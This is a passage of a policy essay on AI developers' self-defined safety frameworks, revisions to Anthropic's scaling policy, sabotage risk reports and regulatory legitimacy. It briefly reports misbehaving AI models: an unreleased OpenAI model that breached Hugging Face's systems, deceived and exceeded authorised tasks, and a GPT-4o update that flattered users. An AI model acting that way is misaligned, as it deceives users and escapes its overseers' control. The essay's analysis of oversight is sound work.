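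The rewrite changed Anthropic's default from strong future safeguards, which it might weaken if competitors lagged, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund thought this was better than keeping a promise the company would not honour. They also preferred it to keeping the promise and then invoking the exception, which would have encouraged Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

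In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz charged that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also objected that the new policy includes no check a model must pass before release, and that it requires a "strong argument" that a risk is under control but lets Anthropic decide whether its own argument is strong. Because Anthropic can also amend the policy at any time, Mowshowitz concluded that it depends on trust.

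Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, as defenders of the rewrite point out, but this answers only part of the criticism. Researchers at GovAI largely accept the company's reasons, but still found that it had given the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has acknowledged that the move away from an implied promise to pause was its biggest change. The policy did guarantee that Anthropic would publish any amendment before it took effect.

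The rewrite also widened parts of the scope. Anthropic added sabotage by its own models as a category of risk, and its new risk reports cover some in-house models. According to Mowshowitz, it recommended that the industry protect model weights against insiders, including the chief executive, which is far broader than its own May 2025 standard. But it removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list without giving a reason.

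### Precautions beyond the text

Developers sometimes do more than their frameworks require. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, as its policy allowed, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company also narrowed the security standard in those safeguards that month.

Anthropic took a similar approach to sabotage. Its 2025 policy required an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The case had to argue in writing that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's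 potential for sabotage. When it launched the previous model, it had promised to write one for every clearly more capable successor.

Anthropic had already written a pilot report on Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, in which it argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. It shared an unredacted version with METR, an outside evaluator, which published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic did the same for Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places.

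When a developer is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, acting as if it has is a good approach, and it removes the temptation to argue over borderline results. This works best when the resulting duty is easy to meet. Writing a report is far easier for a company than delaying a release, so these cases don't show how Anthropic would resolve a doubt that might stop a launch.

OpenAI widened its release rules after a faulty update to GPT-4o. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained in May that its standard tests and its trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, and its release checks included no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users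 what they want to hear. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. This differs from its Preparedness Framework, under which a risk must be measurable before the company will track it. OpenAI had published the version of the framework without persuasion ten days before the GPT-4o update.

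OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, two months after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

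OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical threshold for deception, so the company seems to have applied a standard from outside its list of tracked risks. But the framework calls for some safeguards against misalignment in models with dangerous cyber capabilities, so the decision may also have had a basis in the text. Either way, OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is stronger evidence of restraint than an extra report. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

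### A threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how interpretation and amendment can interact over two years. The company introduced it in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would cross the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper one if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

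Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration in terms of effective compute. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024, the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added the equivalent of a further 2.8-fold, and improvements after training added about threefold. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8 × 3). Two years of such progress in one would be 1,225-fold growth (35 × 35), which the company rounded to about 1,000. Growth on that scale, whether "observed or projected", would cross the upper threshold and require at least ASL-4 security, which is designed to stop theft by states. Anthropic also expected to need an affirmative case.

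In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced both thresholds with a single one, set at the upper level. Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached the lower one. GovAI pointed out that the company no longer promised an affirmative case for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work, although its risk reports might include some of the same material. Mowshowitz argued that the policy needed another threshold between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and runaway AI progress.

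The new wording referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified the rate of progress and said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. But that threshold is probably harder to meet, because progress also depends on computation, and a company whose researchers became twice as productive might still progress less than twice as fast.

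By July, in version 3.4, Anthropic had changed the baseline too. According to Zinner, it now compares current progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Doubling the fastest earlier pace is normally harder than doubling the average. Anthropic had good reasons to make the wording more precise, since the old baseline did not separate the contribution of AI from that of money and staff, but it was redefining the threshold while approaching it.

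Outside evaluators had meanwhile begun checking how Anthropic applied the threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly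 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The two organisations therefore disagreed mainly about how much doubt Anthropic should have expressed publicly. "Less than two" was accurate as a central estimate, but it did not show that the true figure could easily have been two or more.

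METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, estimated that the company's models were now improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the range of uncertainty ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, took this to show that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The range was too wide to settle whether the true figure was just above or just below two, so the answer depended on who was judging and how much certainty they required.

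In the documents for its public share offering, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, when it declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress, it deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page at the time.

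Companies have good reason to count expected progress, because by the time test results show a faster trend, the research behind it is months old, and a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and the material it had redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models.

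The finding also had lighter consequences than it would have had a year earlier. A comparable acceleration would have required security against theft by states under the 2025 policy, but under version 3.4 it leads only to Anthropic's own, more limited plans. These lighter duties may have made it easier to admit that the threshold had been met, which would be consistent with the argument about incentives. Securities law may also have encouraged the admission, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

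### Gaps in the public record

Most of these cases come from Anthropic, which publishes old versions of its policy, marked-up copies and a changelog, so critics can compare the wording line by line. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, previously sceptical of the risk reports, came to value them because the company was disclosing a good deal that it did not have to. Critics have less to find when a developer discloses less, so the number of cases doesn't show that Anthropic amends its scope more often or more freely than other developers.

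Critics and journalists can also notice some decisions more easily than others. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 began because anyone could see that a model was available without its safety document. Outsiders may see nothing when a research director decides that an in-house model has not improved enough to need new tests. Companies like to announce their precautions, but the public may never learn about a model that a developer quietly abandons. Journalists also simplify. AP (2026) opened its account of METR's assessment by stating that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks and had a wide margin of error.

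Nobody can therefore use these cases to estimate how often developers narrow or widen their scope, but they do show how much outsiders could achieve. Google published its model card after criticism, OpenAI released some test results for GPT-4.1, and METR obtained private evidence and could publicly disagree with Anthropic. No outside body could require any of these companies to change its decision. In the early 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, critics could appeal to a state law.

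## Do developers know best which decisions are safety-relevant?

METR could dispute Anthropic's public account of its August risk report only because the company had shown it the private version. Most outsiders see much less. A common defence of letting developers define the scope of their own commitments is that they know far more about their models than anyone else does, so they are best placed to tell which decisions need scrutiny. This argument concerns developers' competence. Whether knowing more would also give them the right to decide for other people is a separate question of authority and consent.

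### What developers know

A developer sees its models before anyone else. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the latest *International AI Safety Report* that leading companies use internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. A company may therefore decide whether to train a model further, or let staff use it, while nobody outside knows the model exists.

The developer also holds the test results and training records, which outsiders cannot easily reproduce. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

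The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

A legislature that acts early may regulate the wrong thing, such as the amount of computation used in training. Developers have since made large gains by letting models compute for longer when they answer, which a limit on training computation does not cover. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that such a limit can miss small models with dangerous abilities and burden evaluators with large, harmless ones.

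All four points are largely true. A research director who has watched an in-house model plan experiments knows things about that model that no legislator could have written into a statute.

### Two ways to use what firms know

Regulators of factories and food plants faced this problem long before AI companies did. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A government can require particular equipment or procedures, or it can limit the harm that results, such as emissions from a chimney. It can also require the firm to plan by identifying its own hazards, choosing controls and checking that they work. Coglianese and Lazer call this last approach management-based regulation. A law that makes developers write and follow a safety framework is an example.

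The approach suits industries where firms differ widely or technology keeps changing, so no single equipment rule fits, and where the government cannot easily measure the harm. Frontier AI meets both conditions, since training methods change quickly and nobody can measure progress by counting catastrophes that have not happened. But Coglianese and Lazer add a condition that is harder to meet. They say the government must be able to check firms' planning, follow-through or both, and penalise failures, unless firms would protect the public for their own reasons.

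Requiring firms to look for problems is sometimes enough to get them to act. Massachusetts requires companies to draw up plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but does not require them to carry them out. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of these saved money.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose a stricter arrangement called enforced self-regulation. Each firm writes rules for its own circumstances. Public interest groups comment on them, and a regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. The firm's own compliance group then monitors its conduct, government inspectors audit that group, and breaking the firm's rules is an offence. Parts of this already existed in American coal mining, where companies wrote roof-support plans and submitted them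 to the government for approval. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received a 60-day prison sentence for failing to follow one, after a roof fall killed a miner.

Braithwaite's research on drug companies supports the claim that insiders know more. At one Australian subsidiary of an American firm, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew the date in advance. Company inspectors were often better trained and could set traps. One manager planted understrength samples to see whether his laboratory staff would report them.

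Yet Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that firms more capable of regulating themselves are "not necessarily more willing" to do it well. Their scheme therefore requires the legislature to set minimum standards and each firm's compliance group to be independent of the managers it monitors. The group's director must tell the regulator whenever management overrules the group, and failing to do so is a crime. Government inspectors still make some visits, and they directly monitor small firms, which cannot sustain an independent compliance group. A developer that publishes a voluntary framework takes only the first step in this scheme, which is to write its own rules.

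### Trust but verify

The main current version of the knowledge argument comes from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, Senate Bill 1047, in September 2024 and asked three experts to lead a report on what the state should do instead. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend an approach they call "trust but verify". They accept that frontier developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. They want government to draw on that expertise but check what developers say through published information, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and reports of harmful incidents.

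Their case rests partly on the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments that act on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence, society may be unprepared or the harm may no longer be preventable. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour rules that produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see California's Senate Bill 53 as a rule of this kind. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives public bodies the power to check their claims.

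The dilemma is a reason to be cautious about any list of risks, whoever writes it. Developers' early choices can also become hard to undo, as Bommasani and colleagues show with the history of the internet. Its designers settled on basic conventions when the network served a small, trusted community. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by 1976, but in 1988 a student's runaway program still infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial.

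Similarly, rapid change is a good reason to make the scope of commitments quick to revise, but it doesn't settle who should revise it. Although legislatures are slow, they can let an agency adjust a threshold, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend mechanisms for replacing the whole measure if it stops working. Developers' own rules also go out of date. Anthropic, for example, needed nine versions of its policy in under three years.

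A harder problem for "trust but verify" is that the verifier may be able to check whether a company follows its plan, but not whether the plan is sound. American rules adopted in 1996 require meat and poultry plants to analyse their hazards and set their own limits at critical points in production. Government inspectors were present in every plant, but according to Coglianese and Lazer they lacked the expertise to judge a plant's plan and could judge only whether the plant was following it. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses.

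Some of these plants may have left hazards out because they lacked skill, not because they were hiding them. The rules may still have helped, since the share of meat samples containing salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, although the figures do not separate the effect of the rules from other causes. But the inspectors on site would have had difficulty noticing a hazard that the plant had left out. An evaluator who checks only whether an AI developer has followed its framework has much the same difficulty, and Stelling and colleagues scored most developers near zero on commitments to search for unidentified risks.

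### Reasons not to look or tell

A developer can share much of what it knows by giving evaluators test results, logs, and access to an unreleased model. Some secrecy is legitimate because disclosure can expose trade secrets or weaken security, and documents can't convey everything that engineers learn by working with a model. But confidential review avoids much of the risk of disclosure, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can make good use of private evidence.

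Outsiders also know things that a developer does not. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, which governments hold. A body that receives reports from several companies can also compare them. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how two competitors of the drug maker Richardson-Merrell tested its drug MER/29 and found it dangerous. They told only Richardson-Merrell, which ignored them. Experts also move between organizations. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the California report, has since joined Anthropic, and someone who co-wrote the Carnegie follow-up now works for California's Office of Emergency Services.

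A company that knows about a risk may have good reason not to disclose it. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm's expertise is most valuable for finding hazards an inspector would miss, which are also the hazards the firm can leave out of its plan with the least risk of being caught. Bommasani and colleagues give two examples. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

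Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, several of which have published a good deal about the dangers of their own models. Their cases show that the best-informed party may be a poor source of information, but not how common concealment is, because they chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome rather than a representative sample of firms.

Honest people can also make biased decisions when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that delaying a launch would cost a company $100 million but prevent any harm. If the model is dangerous, releasing it now would do $900 million of damage, $200 million of it to the company. Someone who counted all the damage would delay if the chance of danger was above about 11 percent (100 ÷ 900), but a company that counted only its own losses would delay only if the chance was above 50 percent (100 ÷ 200). If tests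 suggested a 30 percent chance, the company would launch and the other decision-maker would delay, even if they agreed about the evidence.

Competition makes this worse, because a company that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Braithwaite saw a similar pressure in the drug industry. Compliance staff there generally won promotion by finding and correcting problems, which made them more independent than a cynic would expect. But when a product ran short and major customers threatened to go elsewhere, marketing managers might press the quality controllers to pass a batch that was almost good enough. Companies do sometimes resist this pressure, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The bias matters most in close cases, where a developer's judgement is also hardest to check.

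A duty that depends on an assessment creates a further problem, because it can reward a firm for not assessing. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm looks for hazards if

*E(M)* − *C* > −*P*

where *E(M)* is what it expects to gain from acting on its findings, *C* is the cost of looking and *P* is the expected penalty for not looking. In their example, a firm has a 10 percent chance of discovering an improvement worth $1 million to it, so *E(M)* is $100,000. If looking costs $50,000, the firm will look without any law. Now suppose that a regulator makes firms fix whatever they find, and that there is also a 10 percent chance of finding a problem that costs $2 million to fix. *E(M)* falls to minus $100,000, and the firm will look only if the penalty for not looking is above $150,000. A rule intended to make firms act on their knowledge has given this one a reason to stay ignorant.

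Capability thresholds can work in the same way. If expensive safeguards are required only after a developer finds that an AI model has crossed a threshold, the developer can avoid them by testing less often or less skilfully. Anthropic weakened this incentive in 2026 by reducing the consequences of such a finding. Another remedy implied by the model is to make the assessment itself compulsory and let outsiders see how the company carried it out. The model also supports cruder triggers, such as a fixed date or an amount of computation. These measure danger poorly, but a company cannot avoid them by testing less or testing badly.

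Regulators can discourage honesty too. In 1979, the drug company SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays, reported them and recalled 1.2 million bottles. Its executives told Ayres and Braithwaite they were discouraged when the government's press release implied that officials had discovered the problem and forced the recall.

### Where tests run out

Even a perfectly informed and candid developer could answer only some of the questions about what a safety commitment should cover. Whether a model can do something is a technical question that tests can help answer, but how much risk to accept, and for what benefits, is a question of values. Threshold clauses often combine the two. Bommasani and colleagues quote an example from Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In spring 2025, a model reached Google's threshold for cyberattacks if people could use it to "significantly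 assist with high impact cyber attacks", cutting the overall cost or resources needed at least tenfold.

An attack on a hospital network might cost a criminal group $1 million without AI. Whether the model would reduce this to $100,000 is a technical question. Google's engineers can measure how much skilled work the model replaces, though they may need police or security firms to tell them how criminals operate.

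Choosing a tenfold reduction as the threshold, however, requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. A model that cut the cost of the attack to $200,000 would stay below the threshold, even though groups with that much money could now afford the attack for the first time. Researchers can estimate how many such groups exist and how much damage they would do, but they cannot determine by testing how many extra attacks on hospitals the model's benefits would justify. Somebody must also decide which victims and losses matter enough to count as "high impact". Google DeepMind's later wording, "additional expected harm at severe scale", drops the tenfold figure but does not specify how much harm is severe.

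The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly accepts this. It acknowledges that setting explicit limits on risk involves "normative tradeoffs" and calls for a discussion among many parties. It presents capability thresholds as a practical compromise while risk remains hard to estimate. But it defines them as the capabilities at which a model without safeguards may pose "unacceptable levels of risk", so a company that sets a threshold has already made the same tradeoffs, even if it has discussed them with no one.

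Ayres and Braithwaite separated the two kinds of question in coal mining. They would let each company write the roof plan for its own mine, where local geology and engineering matter most and the miners who work under the roof can object. For coal dust, they wanted a single national limit that no company could negotiate, with miners, insurers and epidemiologists having a say in it alongside mine owners. They thought any mine that could not meet the limit should close. Under the same division, AI developers would design the tests and safeguards for their own models, but they would not choose figures such as the 10 percent chance of a successful weapon in Karnofsky's example.

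## Who has the right to decide which risks count?

A miner can object to a mining company alone choosing how much coal dust he breathes, even if the company knows more about coal dust than any miner does. Critics can similarly object to AI developers alone deciding which risks count. This objection concerns who has the right to decide, so it would apply even to an honest developer that judged every risk correctly. Critics can base it on theories of power, legitimacy or accountability.

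### Control of the agenda

Political scientists once studied power mainly by watching who won when a community made a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that this missed half the subject. Their 1963 paper, *Decisions and Nondecisions*, described the missing half as "nondecision-making". People with power can manipulate a community's values, institutions and procedures so that only issues that are safe for them come up for decision, and they never have to win an argument about the awkward ones.

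For safety frameworks, the argument implies that a developer that writes its own list of risks can leave out an expensive problem so that it never becomes a reason to delay a launch. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list is a partial example, because the framework no longer requires anyone at the company to argue that a persuasive model is safe enough to release. But this doesn't show that OpenAI made the change to avoid a cost.

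Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions confuses covert control with a general bias in how a community thinks. He also argued that nondecisions can be studied in the same way as ordinary decisions. OpenAI's change partly supports him, because the company published its new list and criteria, so outsiders can examine the removal of persuasion like any other decision. When developers have no process for finding unfamiliar risks, the gap may reflect shared habits of thought rather than anyone's choice. The argument about agendas is most persuasive when a company knows of a risk and drops it without explanation, as Anthropic did with nuclear and radiological weapons.

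Bachrach and Baratz also limit what counts as power. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man is a trained soldier who would have obeyed an unarmed sentry too, the sentry has exercised no power over him, because their aims did not conflict. By the same reasoning, a developer's list of risks gives the developer power over the public only where the public would want a different list. Bachrach and Baratz's full definition also requires a threat, and a list of risks contains none, so critics of developers have to rely on the idea of nondecisions.

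Where there is a conflict, Bachrach and Baratz would ask how wide a range of values the power affects, how strongly it affects them and how many people it reaches. A traffic officer has power over people only in their role as motorists. A developer's choice of which risks count also has a narrow range, but it could affect whether people live or die, including many who have never used the developer's products.

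Critics may also have some power over developers. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass does not control Congress, even if every bill passes. Similarly, if a developer omits only the risks it expects the public to let it omit, its critics influence the list without voting on it. They can do this only if they know enough to object.

### Discretion over other people

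The philosopher Philip Pettit offers an objection that would hold even if developers always chose well. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies his theory to AI, quotes his definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that such power counts as domination even when nobody uses it. A slaveholder who leaves enslaved people alone still dominates them, because he could change his mind.

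In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gave the example of the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. Parliament repealed it in the 1760s but declared at the same time that it had the right to tax the colonists as it wished, so they remained under its power even though they no longer paid the tax.

The same argument applies to developers, who can expose outsiders to severe risks and change which of those risks they guard against. Outsiders cannot stop them, so their safety depends on the developers' goodwill. On this view, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra resembled the repeal of the Stamp Act, because both were welcome but left those in power free to decide differently next time. *Digital Domination* calls the remedy "antipower", meaning people's ability to exercise power in return over those who govern their lives. A more cautious developer would make people safer but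 would not give them this power.

The weakest premise is that imposing a risk counts as interfering with someone's choices. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal, not the developer, interferes with the patients. A critic can answer that the developer has already taken away the patients' choice about whether to live with the added risk. But by that standard, every driver dominates every pedestrian. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination", since a kind of power that nobody could escape would not be worth complaining about. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* similarly criticizes defining domination as a mere capacity to interfere, because this can make the concept far too broad.

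Defenders of self-defined scope can also point out that every private firm has some discretion over risks to other people. A supermarket decides how often to check its shelves for hazards, and a car maker decides which faults to look for beyond those the law specifies. If such discretion always gave outsiders a right to decide, hardly any private business would be left. Critics therefore have to explain what makes frontier AI different.

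AI differs from most products because many of the people at risk cannot opt out. A customer who distrusts a chatbot can switch to another, but switching would not protect anyone from an epidemic that someone else used AI to cause. The possible harm is also far greater, since OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

The third difference is that AI developers face no outside limit on risk. An aircraft maker has wide freedom in its designs, but it does not decide how often a fault may bring down an aeroplane. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite an American standard under which faults that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

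Together, these differences justify outside control over whether commitments cover the severe risks that a developer imposes on people who have not agreed to them. They give much less support for outside control over a chatbot's tone, which paying customers can judge for themselves. Giving the power to a government would not end the problem. Republican philosophers such as Pettit worry about domination by the state as well as by private parties.

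### Accepting risks on behalf of others

Koessler and colleagues point out that when a company releases a model, it might be accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone will acquire a biological weapon. Most of the people such a weapon could kill have no connection with the company. The argument from legitimacy is about who authorised the company to accept that risk for them.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed a widely used account of legitimacy while studying the European Union. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), he treats legitimacy as what obliges people to comply with decisions that go against their interests, even when they could easily get away with disobeying. Its two main sources in modern democracies are input legitimacy, which comes from institutions that make decisions responsive to what the governed want,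 and output legitimacy, which comes from solving their common problems effectively. Scharpf argues that decisions that significantly affect life, liberty or property need a stronger justification than those that leave everyone better off, and that strength in one source cannot fully make up for a deficit in the other.

The case against letting developers decide is that choosing which catastrophic risks to guard against affects people's lives, so the choice needs a strong justification, including some link to what those people want. Developers have no such link, so by this argument they can advise on the list of risks but should not make the final decision.

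The signatories at Seoul promised to take input from "trusted actors", but consulting outsiders does not give a company the authority it lacks, because the company still makes the decision. Letting users vote would not be enough either. Scharpf notes that not every group forms a political community in which a majority may legitimately bind the rest. A chatbot's users, scattered across many countries, hardly form one, and a vote among them would leave out everyone who is at risk but does not use the chatbot.

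Central banks also make momentous decisions without standing for election, but Scharpf argues that legislation normally sets their purposes and the means they may use, and legislators can overrule them or end their independence. A legislature could also overrule an AI developer by passing a law. If it doesn't, that does not necessarily mean it has given the developer a mandate, because legislators may be unable to agree or may not know what the company is doing.

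*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about AI, rating developers' voluntary commitments as failing on both legitimacy and accountability. It points out that officials and executives negotiated the White House commitments without public deliberation or legislation. Developers also choose one scope and apply it in every country, whatever people there would prefer.

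*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private rules for AI can work like public authority without public authorisation, and that even improved company procedures lack a credible link to an identifiable political community. Its proposed remedies include legal limits on companies' rulebooks and ways for affected people to contest them. These are arguments about rights, so they don't show that publicly chosen rules would prevent more harm.

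Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", although companies now make the value judgements involved whenever they train or release a model.

Koessler and colleagues report that, in other industries, the accepted likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference. Some of this probably reflects differences in the benefits and in the cost of precautions, but the range also shows that public authorities have not found a single correct figure. This is compatible with the argument from legitimacy, which does not depend on public authorities choosing better than a company would.

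Private bodies sometimes acquire a recognised right to set rules. Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008) studies regulation in which the state is not the only authority or plays no part. In the sociological sense she uses, a regulator is legitimate if both those it regulates and those it claims to act for accept its right to govern. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry, has no legal mandate, but many companies in the industry accept it.

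Black says a regulator can claim legitimacy on four grounds: its respect for written rules and fair procedures, the justice of its aims, its expertise and results, or its democratic character. Developers' best claim rests on expertise and results, but it may cover only some of what they do. Black cites an argument that ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, is legitimate when it coordinates technical matters but not when it makes broader policy, because it decides behind closed doors and few people can participate. By the same reasoning, a developer could legitimately design the tests for its models but not set the acceptable level of risk.

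A developer also differs from the Forest Stewardship Council in that it sets rules for itself. When other firms accept the council's rules, that is some evidence of the council's legitimacy, but a developer's acceptance of its own rules is no evidence at all. Its legitimacy depends on whether the people it claims to act for accept them. Anthropic says its policy is meant to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", but the public did not appoint the company to make that comparison and cannot dismiss it.

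### Results, good structures and the lack of an alternative

Defenders of developers have three replies to the argument from legitimacy. The first is that people care more about being safe than about who keeps them safe. Scharpf himself counts good results as a source of legitimacy, and developers have sometimes taken costly precautions that no law required.

However, good results are hard to recognise when the harm is rare. If a company's choices created a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, it would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A few years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the company had chosen its scope well. A regulator's results would be just as hard to judge, but its authority would not rest on results alone.

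The second reply is that some companies have set up structures to serve the public. Anthropic, for example, has its Long-Term Benefit Trust and promises to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Such structures may lead executives to give more weight to outsiders' interests. But they do not give outsiders a say, and the company still decides whether one person's benefit justifies another's risk.

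The most convincing reply is that no public authority is ready to take over the whole task. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that a US executive order revoked earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements. Somebody has to decide what to test before the next model comes out, and a developer that waited for a mandate might test nothing. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, although they think regulators would have a better claim to set them.

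This justifies a temporary role. After a road accident, a passer-by may direct traffic until the police arrive, but that doesn't give him the right to set the speed limit. Anthropic accepts much of this point. It says the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

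Developers differ in how much control they would give outside bodies. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. Anthropic wants an agency that can test models and block their release, and Microsoft proposed a licensing body in 2023. Google prefers that developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body that the government would supervise. OpenAI wants a central government testing body but does not address whether it could block a release. Meta rejects the idea of review before release.

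Some arrangements fall between self-regulation and full public control. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers private bodies that would oversee developers. But such a system would have to decide whether to allow openly available models at the frontier, and the paper describes that choice as a matter of both "technocracy and politics".

Private rule-makers that want public backing may have to accept public oversight. Black gives the example of the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose standards the European Union wrote into law. The EU and the United States then demanded a monitoring body to strengthen public oversight of the board, because they did not think expertise in accounting was enough to justify its authority. An AI developer whose framework became the basis of a legal duty could expect similar demands.

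### Answering for what a framework leaves out

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a person or a body such as a court or parliament. The actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor must face the possibility of consequences.

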